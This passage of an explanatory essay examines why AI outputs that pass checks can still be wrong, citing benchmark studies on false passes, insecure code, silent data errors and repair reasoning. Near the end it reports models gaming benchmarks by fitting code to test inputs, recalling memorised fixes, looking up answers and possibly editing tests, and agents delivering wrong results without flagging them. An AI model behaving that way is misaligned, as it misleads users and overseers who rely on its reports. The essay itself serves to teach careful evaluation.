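| Retry until pass, hard tasks | 400 | 80 | 320 | 20% |
| Retry until pass, all tasks | 800 | 431 | 369 | 54% |

Retrying changes the mix of tasks that passing outputs come from, but not the odds that a passing output for a given task is right. A passing output for an easy task has an 88 per cent chance of being right whether it came from the first attempt or the fifth. Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, while most hard ones fail and are retried until an output passes, and that output is usually wrong. Of the 445 passes that retries add, only 184 are right.

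A user often cannot tell which kind of task they have, but the number of failures is a clue. In this example, 69 per cent of tasks that fail once are hard, as are 91 per cent of those that fail three times. An output that passes on the first attempt has a 70 per cent chance of being right. That chance falls to 58 per cent for a pass on the second attempt, 45 per cent on the third and 34 per cent on the fourth. This is a further reason to give up after a few failed repairs, or at least to check a late success more carefully than an early one.

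*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows in general that if a check sometimes accepts wrong answers, no number of retries can raise accuracy above the share of passing answers that are right. A weaker model with unlimited attempts may therefore never match a stronger model's first answer. In the example above, a model that got 60 per cent of all the tasks right at the first attempt would beat the retrying model's 54 per cent without any trial.

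Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short programming exercises, using each exercise's original tests as the check and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts because the exercises split fairly sharply into easy and hard ones, and the easy ones dropped out early, leaving mostly hard ones for later attempts. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference. All of these models are old, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model whose check has a false-pass rate above zero.

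How many attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a false pass does. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a false pass as four times as bad as a correct program was good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they counted nothing against the attempts themselves. Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why. On a hard exercise, an attempt produces a correct program 13 per cent of the time. The check passes a quarter of the wrong programs, so about 22 per cent of attempts end in a false pass. If a false pass does more than about three-fifths as much harm as a correct program does good, further attempts at hard exercises do more harm than good on average.

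Iyengar derives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a right output after at most *N* independent attempts at one task. If *s* = *ct* + (1 − *c*)*f* is the chance that any one attempt passes, the result is

(*ct*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

The second factor is the chance that at least one output passes, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The first factor is the formula for a single pass, which does not contain *N*. So once an output has passed, generating more and choosing among the passes at random gains nothing, and the user needs a harder trial instead.

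In the same study, the false-pass rate rose with a model's ability, from 1.5 per cent of wrong programs for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs from weaker models are wrong more often. Both findings can hold because a strong model writes few wrong programs, so most of its passing programs can be right even if a larger share of its wrong ones pass. When a user switches to a better model, the old trial may therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes.

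In simulations for *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), false passes sometimes raised the number of problems solved when many problems shared a fixed number of attempts. They ended the work on hard problems sooner, which left more attempts for the rest. Someone with a single problem doesn't get this benefit and is left with a wrong answer.

Real attempts are less independent than those in the example. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, examined published results for a coding agent that solved 76.1 per cent of a set of software problems at the first attempt. If every attempt at every problem had the same chance of success, the agent would have solved 98.6 per cent within three attempts, but it solved only 81.2 per cent. Yang attributes the shortfall to failed attempts, which he says stay in the conversation and mislead the model. The evidence for this is weak, because Yang calculated the size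 of the effect from the same 81.2 per cent it is supposed to explain, and a mixture of easy and hard problems could produce a similar shortfall.

Hard problems clearly explain part of why retries succeed less often than equal chances would predict. One agent, which started afresh each time and so could not copy its earlier answers, solved 33.2 per cent of problems at the first attempt and 49.5 per cent within five. If every attempt at every problem had the same chance of success, it would have solved 86.7 per cent. Gumaan showed that copying also plays a part in small models. If a model repeats a wrong answer, it will usually fail the same trial again, and the retry is wasted. A revision that passes the trial without fixing the fault is more dangerous, because it raises the false-pass rate from one attempt to the next.

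None of this applies when the false-pass rate is zero. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. It accepts no invalid proof, so a model can make any number of attempts. The user still has to check that the statement proved is the one they meant.

### What a long run of successes shows

Repeated use of one output is different from repeated attempts to produce one. Suppose the user repairs the script and then uses it 300 times without a failure. If each use independently has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). With 300 uses, a script that failed more than about 1 per cent of the time would have less than a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures, so the user can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher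 than that.

The bound holds only for conditions like those tried. Three hundred photographs from one camera provide no information about a new phone that stores the date in a different format. Also, 300 uses are not always 300 independent trials. Photographs from a single afternoon share a camera, settings and time zone, so for many faults they amount to little more than one trial.

The rule also covers only failures that the user would have noticed. After 300 apparently clean uses, the bound is 2 per cent if half of all failures are silent errors, and 10 per cent if nine in ten are.

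Even a real bound of 1 per cent may be less reassuring than it sounds. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if a tester knows nothing about a system except that it has run for some period without failure, the chance that it will get through another period of the same length is only about even. By the same reasoning, the user with 300 clean uses has roughly a one-in-two chance of completing the next 300 without a failure.

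Ruling out rare failures through use is impractical because the number of uses needed grows as the tolerable failure rate shrinks. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 uses without a failure, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million. For software that controls an aircraft, engineers have aimed at fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a tester would need 3 billion hours of operation without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would still take more than three centuries.

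Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined whether the problem could be avoided by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions outvote any that fails. If the versions failed independently, modestly reliable versions could be combined into a very reliable system. But experiments had cast doubt on that independence, and showing it at such low failure rates would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

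Ordinary users face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a model's wiring advice is safe except in a situation that arises once in 10,000 uses, when it starts a fire. There is a 97 per cent chance that 300 uses would pass without a fire. The false-pass rate for that fault is therefore 0.97, so 300 uses without a fire barely change the odds that the advice is safe.

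## Examining software that already passes its tests

Programmers usually write tests for a new program rather than use it 300 times before they trust it. Tests are short pieces of code that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Because they run automatically, researchers can test thousands of AI-written programs and then examine more closely the ones that passed. Software therefore provides the best measurements of how often a model's output is wrong despite passing its trial.

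Suppose the renaming script comes with ten tests and passes them all. The tests may have left out a case, such as a photograph without a recorded date. The script might also do damage that no test checks for, such as deleting the record of where each picture was taken. It might be safe with the user's own pictures but unsafe with a file that a stranger has doctored. It might also work as designed but do the wrong job. If the user wanted local time on holiday photographs and the model assumed the time at home, it probably made the same assumption in any tests it wrote.

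### Patches that maintainers would turn down

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that were reported and later fixed in open-source Python projects. An agent receives the problem report and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some should start to pass once the problem is solved, and others check that existing functions still work.

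In March 2026 the research group METR compared these tests with the judgement of people who maintain such projects. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems and decided whether they would merge each one into the project's main code. They did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. The patches came from five models, ranging in age from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the 296 had passed the benchmark's tests.

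Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34 per cent scores 50 per cent. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated test scores, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

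The adjustment assumes that the maintainers were as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. METR thinks the maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the 68 per cent figure slightly too high and the adjusted gap slightly too large.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had faults in core functionality, meaning they did not solve the reported problem or had bugs. Some broke other code in the project. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better overall than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in core functionality. The later improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 did substantially worse than the Anthropic models.

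A patch that passes its tests is a false pass if it leaves the problem unsolved or breaks something else. Bad writing makes a working patch a false pass only if the user also needs code that other people can maintain. The figure of one half therefore overstates the problem for someone who only wants a script that works. But even when METR counted as a pass every patch that a maintainer considered more than 80 per cent of the way to acceptable, the models' scores were still about half of their automated ones, so the rejected patches were not mostly near misses.

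METR does not conclude that models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and could not revise their work after a review, whereas human contributors usually can. The study used part of one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and its newest model dates from 2025. Acceptance rates seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR calls the evidence for this weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that were the best at their release.

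The human patches in this study changed about 17 lines on average. METR (2025) had already found, using one model and 18 tasks, that automated scores overestimate what agents can do. The human changes in those tasks averaged more than 500 lines. According to Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post about METR's results, the length of task that models complete half the time falls from 50 minutes to 8 minutes under the stricter standard of a maintainer's approval.

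### Faults that further tests exposed

Maintainers judge style as well as behaviour, so their decisions are an indirect measure of false passes. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured false passes more directly by running further tests on 877 patches that had passed. Three agents, all now old, had written the patches for SWE-bench Verified.

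The benchmark runs only the test files that the human programmers edited when they fixed the problem. When the researchers ran all the tests in each project, 7.8 per cent of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed. One of them changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, the information a site keeps about a visitor. The new encoding did not match Django's existing decoding function. One of Django's existing tests exposed the mismatch, but the benchmark had not run it.

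Wang, Pradel and Liu then had a model write tests intended to give different results for the agent's patch and the human one. They found that 29.6 per cent of the passing patches behaved differently from the human ones. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy failed to create a point in a particular mode because a check wrongly identified its real coordinates as imaginary. The agent's patch switched off the check in that mode. This removed the error and the tests passed, but SymPy then also accepted imaginary coordinates.

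A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51, presumably because many problem reports don't specify exactly what the program should do. Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the reported problem but broke something else, and 6 solved it only for some inputs.

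Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 11 per cent of the passing patches were wrong. The estimate is conservative because it counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. It is far below METR's figure of one half, partly because METR's maintainers rejected working code for poor quality and partly because the agents differed. The three agents passed the tests on 58 per cent of the problems. If all the patches that failed were wrong, the tests' false-pass rate, the share of wrong patches that passed, was about 13 per cent.

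### Working code with security holes

Ordinary tests are worst at finding security faults. Such a fault does nothing until someone deliberately exploits it, so the software can pass its tests and seem normal to its user. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often recent models write code that works but has such faults. They took 150 real security faults, removed the code around each one, and asked agents to write it again. They set three tasks for each fault: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do but did not mention security. One set of hidden tests checked whether the software worked, and another carried out a known attack on the running program.

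The six models passed the functional tests on 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of the 450 tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on far fewer. Claude Fable 5 did best, passing both on 25.1 per cent, while the others did so on 16.4 to 24.7 per cent. About 28 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were also secure.

In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt the part of a Java application that imports data from uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a fault they exposed in the handling of corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all 4 security tests. Kimi K3 had read the files with a tool that creates whichever of the program's components an uploaded file specifies, which an attacker can exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same tool and passed all the tests.

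The benchmark measures how often models avoid serious faults where they are known to occur. Every task came from a place where earlier code had contained such a fault, and the researchers favoured the more difficult cases for most of the benchmark. These figures therefore do not mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure.

Models did best at avoiding memory-safety traps, where the protection is a check inside the code they are writing, such as whether a list is long enough. Across all six models, 34.3 per cent of those solutions were functional and secure. The figure was 0.7 per cent when the program had to withhold certain data, because what to withhold depended on a policy nobody had stated.

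One sentence asking for secure code helped three of the four models the researchers retested. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of functional and secure solutions rose from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent, and it completed almost as many tasks as before. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only 1.1 percentage points. The reminder is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but more than half of the tasks still ended in failure or insecure code.

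*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025, had reported a similar gap. Vibe coding means describing a program to an agent and accepting the code with little or no inspection. On 186 Python tasks, the agent that produced the most working code, using Claude Sonnet 4, passed the functional tests 57.0 per cent of the time and both the functional and security tests 11.8 per cent of the time. In one solution, a function for checking passwords returned immediately if an account had no usable password. A secure version would run a dummy check so that the response took about as long as usual. With the agent's version, an attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the responses, while people logging in normally would notice nothing.

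Zhao and colleagues found that telling the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised its rate of functional and secure solutions only from 11.8 to 15.1 per cent. One sentence had a large effect in the later study, but Zhao's agents already had a general reminder about security in every run, and the hint was added to that. Newer models may also make better use of a reminder. In Zhao's benchmark, however, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same agent software, but only about 35 per cent of either model's working solutions were secure.

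Agents may stop too early. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the steps that GPT-5.6 Sol and a less secure model, Qwen 3.5 35B, took on tasks where both had produced working code. Qwen was less than half as likely as Sol to plan and test for security needs that the request had left out, and it tended to stop once the functional tests passed. The final result correlated more strongly with differences in planning (0.50) and in writing protective code (0.65) than with differences in testing (0.19), so asking an agent to consider the risks before it starts may help more than asking it for more tests.

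### Normal-looking results from data analysis

When a program produces a number or a table, the user may have nothing to compare it with. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent had scored zero on one of three benchmarks. In 405 of them (70 per cent), the agent had delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no problem, even though it was designed to check its work repeatedly. In one run, the agent had to put two top-five lists side by side, but it paired every entry in the first list with every entry in the second and returned a tidy table of 25 rows.

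The researchers then built a system that compares each step with the data. It blocks any attempt to combine two tables without a rule for matching their rows. If it has a complete list of countries that includes "USA", it also rejects a search for "United States", which would find nothing. Silent errors fell from 405 to 289 across the 1,054 tasks. Mistakes in transforming the data fell most, from 12.4 to 3.7 per cent of delivered results. Mistakes about which data to use fell only slightly, from 17.6 to 15.6 per cent. It is much harder to check automatically that two tables are the right ones for the question than that they fit together.

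Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, found silent errors in an agent built for astrophysics. On one calculation, most runs left out a setting and produced a curve that was wrong by a factor of about 100,000. An astrophysicist would probably notice the error, but the code ran normally and the file had the right format. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, for this and the other shorter calculations, so their error rates may be a poor guide to current models.

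The longer tasks included a subtler trap. Rawat and Flek asked for two quantities from a set of supernova measurements, including the present expansion rate of the universe. Those measurements cannot determine the expansion rate without a separate measure of distance. In all four completed runs, the agent still presented a value as a measurement, though it only reflected the range that the analysis had allowed at the start. Rerunning the code would not have exposed the mistake, because the code did what the request asked. The user needed to know that the request could not be met with those data.

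### Repeated runs that make the same mistake

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about trusting an answer because it keeps coming back when a request is repeated. Four models each tried 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified five times, starting afresh each time. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, but on 19 of the 50 problems all five patches failed the tests. The same thing happened on 33 problems with Llama 4, 7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On most problems, a model's five runs either all succeeded or all failed.

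The model often misunderstood the problem in the same way each time. In one case, the astronomy library Astropy was silently converting one kind of data into another, and the right fix was to remove four lines that did the conversion. In all five runs, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning about it. GPT-5 also made this mistake in every run.

Mehta calls the wrong patches for a problem "nearly identical", which is stronger than the measurements support. On a measure of textual overlap, GPT-5's wrong patches for the same problem scored 0.27 on average, compared with 0.01 for patches to different problems. On a measure that better reflects meaning, the scores were 0.85 and 0.53. The patches were clearly related, but patches for the same fault in the same file will have something in common.

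If a misunderstanding produces a wrong answer in every run, agreement between runs is little evidence that the answer is right, however similar or different the text was. Agreement between several models was similarly weak evidence in Iyengar's study. Disagreement is more useful, because if two versions of the renaming script give the same photograph different names, at least one version is wrong and the user knows which photograph to check.

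Mehta also tried to prevent the misunderstandings by asking the agents to state how they understood the fault before editing anything, but this made almost no difference. Claude's success rate went from 65.2 to 64.8 per cent and GPT-5's from 44.4 to 46.0 per cent. In another experiment, the agents received an old problem report and code in which the fault had already been fixed. Every model changed the correct code in at least 60 per cent of its runs.

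### Tests that reject correct work

Faulty tests may explain some of the failures in these studies. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI concluded that 59.4 per cent had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution using any other name would fail. In another, the description covered one bug while the tests covered three.

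OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, where bad tests are most likely. But even if the other 362 problems had no faults, about 16 per cent of the benchmark would be flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated between 5 and 10 per cent. Some of GPT-5's failures on the 19 problems it failed five times in Mehta's study could therefore be false fails. METR found little sign of this in its own sample, where maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected good work on only one. OpenAI probably found more bad tests because it looked only at problems that o3 had repeatedly failed.

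OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated process with human supervision flagged 27.4 per cent of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a group of engineers flagged 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 per cent. Many of these tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions. Others had tests that accepted incomplete work. The engineers considered accepting incomplete work the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent for the automated process.

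OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks score, so it has an interest in blaming the tests for failures. But its findings also cast doubt on successes. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

A model can pass a test without doing the work the test was meant to check. With access to the tests, it can write code that returns the expected results only for those inputs. It may also have learned the answer beforehand. All the frontier models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the human-written fix, or exact details of the problem report, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. In one, the tests required an option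 called `edit_only`, which the problem report did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included information from the project's later release notes.

An agent can also look the answer up. A project's stored history may include the later fix, and GitHub may have a public copy. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes removing the history and blocking access to GitHub before running agents, and warns that more powerful models may still find other ways to game the benchmark. How often this happens depends heavily on what the agent can see and edit, so a rate measured on one benchmark is a poor guide to the rate on another. Someone using an agent at home usually gives it access to both the program and the tests, so when it reports that everything passes, they should check whether it changed the tests.

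### Choosing a stronger trial

Adding tests that the model has not seen takes little effort. For the renaming script, the user could set aside copies of a few awkward photographs: two taken in the same minute, one without a date, one from another phone and one from a trip abroad. Hidden tests prevent the model from fitting its code to the examples. If the user writes down the expected names before running the script, the tests also don't depend on the model's understanding of the request, as tests written by the agent do. When Mehta told GPT-5 to write a test that exposed the fault before attempting a fix, its success rate stayed at 44 per cent. The user should test only for what the request asked for, because testing for an unstated preference about file names would repeat the mistake in OpenAI's examples.

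Finding security faults requires inputs designed to do harm. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, confirmed 170 security failures among 1,030 runs of older agents whose code had passed functional checks. One agent had to repair a program that built a system command from user-supplied text. It limited the text's length but left the dangerous command in place. The repair passed because the tests used only harmless text, though a single malicious input could have exposed the remaining fault.

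How much a program needs testing with hostile inputs depends on who can supply its inputs. A script that handles only the user's own photographs hardly needs it, while a website that accepts uploads from strangers certainly does. A specialist should also review anything that stores passwords or other people's data.

Using the program by hand is a particularly good way to discover that a request was misunderstood. People can often recognise a wrong result even if they never wrote down what they wanted. Someone who opens the 25-row table will see at once that it is not two top-five lists side by side, and someone who knows when they had lunch in Tokyo will notice that the photograph has the wrong time. But a user would be very unlikely to notice the delay that reveals usernames.

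A maintainer or other experienced programmer can find faults in code that no test reaches and judge how a change will affect the rest of a project. This takes time, and one reviewer's decision is not conclusive, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of human patches that their projects had once accepted. AI reviewers are cheaper, but those in Bai's study missed security faults that remained in the finished code. The study covered only faults that got through, so it can't show how many the reviewers caught.

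A formal proof can cover every input. A programmer states precisely what the program must do, such as never give two photographs the same name, and a proof checker confirms that the code always does it. This would rule out the clash that a trial with ten random photographs almost never reveals. But the proof covers only the stated property, and it relies on assumptions about the rest of the computer. A script could provably give every photograph a different name and still take the date from the wrong place. Writing the statement and the proof also takes skill, and the work is easier to justify for software that many people depend on than for fifteen lines that one person will use once.

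Wu and colleagues argue that security tests should judge code only by its behaviour, not by what it looks like. Human review is too slow for large amounts of code, AI judges can be fooled, and many automatic tools look for suspicious patterns in the text without running the program. Their experts found that some older security tests would pass a program just because it contained certain comments, which have no effect on what it does. Wu and colleagues therefore attacked the running program instead. As a safeguard, they pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and made sure that it still failed.

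The inconsistency of human reviewers strengthens this case, as does METR's suggestion that standards for code may change once agents write and review more of it. If nobody will read a script, its style hardly matters. But people can observe behaviour only on the inputs they try, whereas someone reading the code can find a line that mishandles undated photographs before one turns up. Checking behaviour is enough for a script that runs once on copies of 1,200 photographs, because the user can inspect the entire result before deleting anything. A program that will keep running on new inputs also needs someone to read its code, or at least a much wider set of tests.

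## Separating a working repair from a true explanation

A user can read a renaming script to see how it works, but the owner of a washing machine has to infer the fault from how the machine behaves after a repair. A repair can succeed even when the explanation behind it is false.

Suppose the filter was clean, and the model's next diagnosis is a faulty drain pump, the small motor that pushes water out through the hose. The user buys a new pump for £30, switches the machine off at the wall and bails out the drum. They pull two hoses and an electrical connector off the old pump. When they fit the new one and restore the power, the drum empties.

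The model's advice to replace the pump worked, but its explanation, that the pump had failed, is still in doubt. Replacing a pump always involves several other changes to the machine, and any of them might have fixed the problem.

| What may have been wrong | What would have cured it | A trial of this account |
|---|---|---|
| The pump had failed | The new pump | Refit the old pump: the water should stay |
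| Debris had jammed the pump or blocked a hose | Pulling off the hoses, which released the debris | Before buying a pump, clean the old one and the hoses: the drum should empty |
| The connector was loose | Pushing the connector on firmly | Before buying a pump, unplug the connector and push it back: the drum should empty |
| The control electronics had frozen | Cutting the power | Before buying a pump, switch off at the wall for ten minutes: the drum should empty |

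If the user refits the old pump and the water stays in the drum, the pump was very probably at fault, unless the connector is loose this time. If the drum empties, the old pump was fine, but the user still doesn't know which of the other explanations is true. The user can no longer test them, because the debris is gone, the connector is tight and the electronics have restarted.

The user learns little about the cause from the successful repair, as some invented numbers show. Before the repair, the user might give the pump a 40 per cent chance of being at fault, debris 25, the electronics 10 and the connector 5. The remaining 20 per cent covers faults that a new pump would not cure, such as a blocked waste pipe under the sink. The empty drum rules out only those faults, so the chance that the pump was at fault rises from 40 to 50 per cent.

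Suppose the user had first tried cutting the power, then reseating the connector, then cleaning the pump and hoses, running the drain programme after each step. If none of these had worked, the chance that the pump was at fault would have been 67 per cent before the user fitted a new one, and close to 100 per cent once the drum emptied. Trying the free steps first might also have saved the £30.

*Debugging the Washing Machine (and Myself)* (2025) describes a real case similar to the frozen electronics. A blogger gave ChatGPT two error codes from his washing machine. ChatGPT interpreted them as a motor control fault and a water supply problem, and suggested a reset sequence. After the reset, the machine drained and unlocked, and the blogger felt that he finally understood the codes. But the successful reset is little evidence that either the motor control or the water supply was faulty, and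 if either was, the fault may still be there.

Few people investigate further once the machine works. Refitting the old pump takes time, may wet the floor and can only turn a working machine into a broken one. Refitting makes sense if the shop will refund the new pump, or if a landlord has six machines of the same model and wants to know whether to stock spares. Otherwise, it is easier to keep the old pump and look inside it for a hair tie or a coin.

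The user can conclude that this procedure worked on this machine this time, but not that the pump was the cause or that a new pump will fix the problem next time. If a coin had jammed the old pump, another coin could jam the new one, and the useful lesson would have been to empty pockets before washing.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

People can improve a device considerably without learning how it works. Maxime Derex and colleagues showed this in an experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019. French university students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre sloping track by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on where the wheel's centre of mass was at the start.

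The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. That is equivalent to cutting the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. The average score for understanding was 4.60 out of 10 for the first person and 4.47 for the fifth, so the students had built faster wheels without understanding them better.

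In 14 further chains, each student could also pass on a short written theory. Speeds rose at a similar rate, and understanding again barely changed overall, but the theories affected what people tried. Students who inherited a theory about keeping the weights near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They understood that principle better than students who inherited no theory, but understood the centre of mass less well. The reverse happened with theories about the centre of mass. An incomplete explanation can therefore stop people from noticing what it leaves out, even while their results improve.

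The experiment does not show that understanding is useless. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes a critic, Morin, who points out that the students did not move the weights at random but avoided arrangements that were bad in every respect. In a partial replication that François Osiurak and colleagues published in 2021, understanding improved along with the wheel. Even so, a better wheel was not reliable evidence that its builder understood it, just as getting a washing machine to drain is not reliable evidence that its owner understands the fault.

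### When a false theory chooses the substitute

A false explanation may do no harm while people repeat exactly the procedure that worked, but it can mislead them when they use it to decide which parts of the procedure they can change, as happened with citrus fruit and scurvy.

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six different treatments to six pairs of sailors with scurvy. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice generally in the 1790s, and scurvy largely disappeared from its ships. The juice worked because it contained vitamin C, but chemists did not identify the vitamin until the twentieth century, and many doctors had credited the juice's acidity.

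In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Lime juice is at least as acidic as lemon juice, so the acid theory gave no reason to object. But it contains much less vitamin C, and processing and storage destroyed much of that. In 1918 Harriette Chick and colleagues in London tested the juices on animals and found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was almost useless.

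For years hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and most crews reached fresh food before scurvy could develop. Their health was no longer a good test of the lime juice. Then scurvy broke out on the British Arctic Expedition of 1875–76, which carried lime juice. Some doctors came to doubt citrus altogether and blamed tainted tinned meat. The false theory had led people to accept a bad substitute, whose failure then discredited a good remedy.

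Lind's experiment already contained evidence against the acid theory. One pair of sailors had taken vinegar and another diluted sulphuric acid, and neither pair recovered like the pair who ate fruit. Someone choosing a substitute for lemons could have asked what lemons had that vinegar lacked. Similarly, someone who wants to skip part of a successful repair next time needs to know which part fixed the problem.

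### Whether success is evidence of truth

Philosophers have long argued about a broader version of the washing-machine inference. Scientific realism is the view that successful scientific theories are at least roughly true, including their claims about things nobody can see. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If there were no atoms, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that atomic theory led to so many accurate predictions.

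Larry Laudan replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) with a list of once-successful theories that are false by modern standards, including the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and the theory that light is a wave in an invisible substance called the ether. The ether theory is an especially awkward case for Putnam. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a competition. Siméon Poisson, a judge who rejected the theory, calculated that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot.

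The main realist reply is that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos defend versions of this view, and John Worrall points out that some of Fresnel's equations survive in the later electromagnetic theory of light. On this account, the success of Fresnel's theory came from its equations, and the ether contributed nothing. Kyle Stanford objects that scientists can identify the parts responsible for a theory's success only in hindsight. Most physicists in Fresnel's century thought a wave needed something to travel through, so the ether seemed necessary to them.

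Bas van Fraassen explains the success of scientific theories without appealing to truth. Scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the survivors succeed. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender argued in 2004 that there is also a problem with the prior, the share of candidate theories that are true. Suppose that one candidate theory in a hundred is roughly true and always succeeds, while one false theory in twenty also succeeds. Then only about one successful theory in six is true. Nobody knows the real numbers, so Putnam's argument alone cannot settle whether success indicates truth.

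In judging a repair, how severe the test was matters more than whether realism is right in general. A false theory of light had little chance of predicting a bright spot in a shadow, but a washing machine can easily drain after a repair based on a false diagnosis. It therefore helps to ask the model, before the repair, what else should be true if its diagnosis is right. If the diagnosis is that the pump's winding has burnt through, a meter should show a break in the pump's circuit when the machine is unplugged and the pump is tested. Finding that break would support the explanation far more than the empty drum does.

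### Right answers from invalid reasoning

In mathematics, graders can check both a model's answer and its explanation, so they can measure how often the answer is right and the explanation wrong. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives examples of how this happens. In one, the problem asks for the sum of two numbers. The correct method and an invalid one produce different pairs (9 and 20, 7 and 22), but both pairs add up to 29. In another, a model solves a wrong equation, gets −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, 73, without explanation.

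In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues had mathematics graduate students examine solutions by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems. The models gave the right final answer to 117, but the graders found sound reasoning behind only 58 of these, or 49.6 per cent. They found none behind the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The graders failed a solution if any single step did not follow, including when a model tried a few cases and assumed that the pattern continued.

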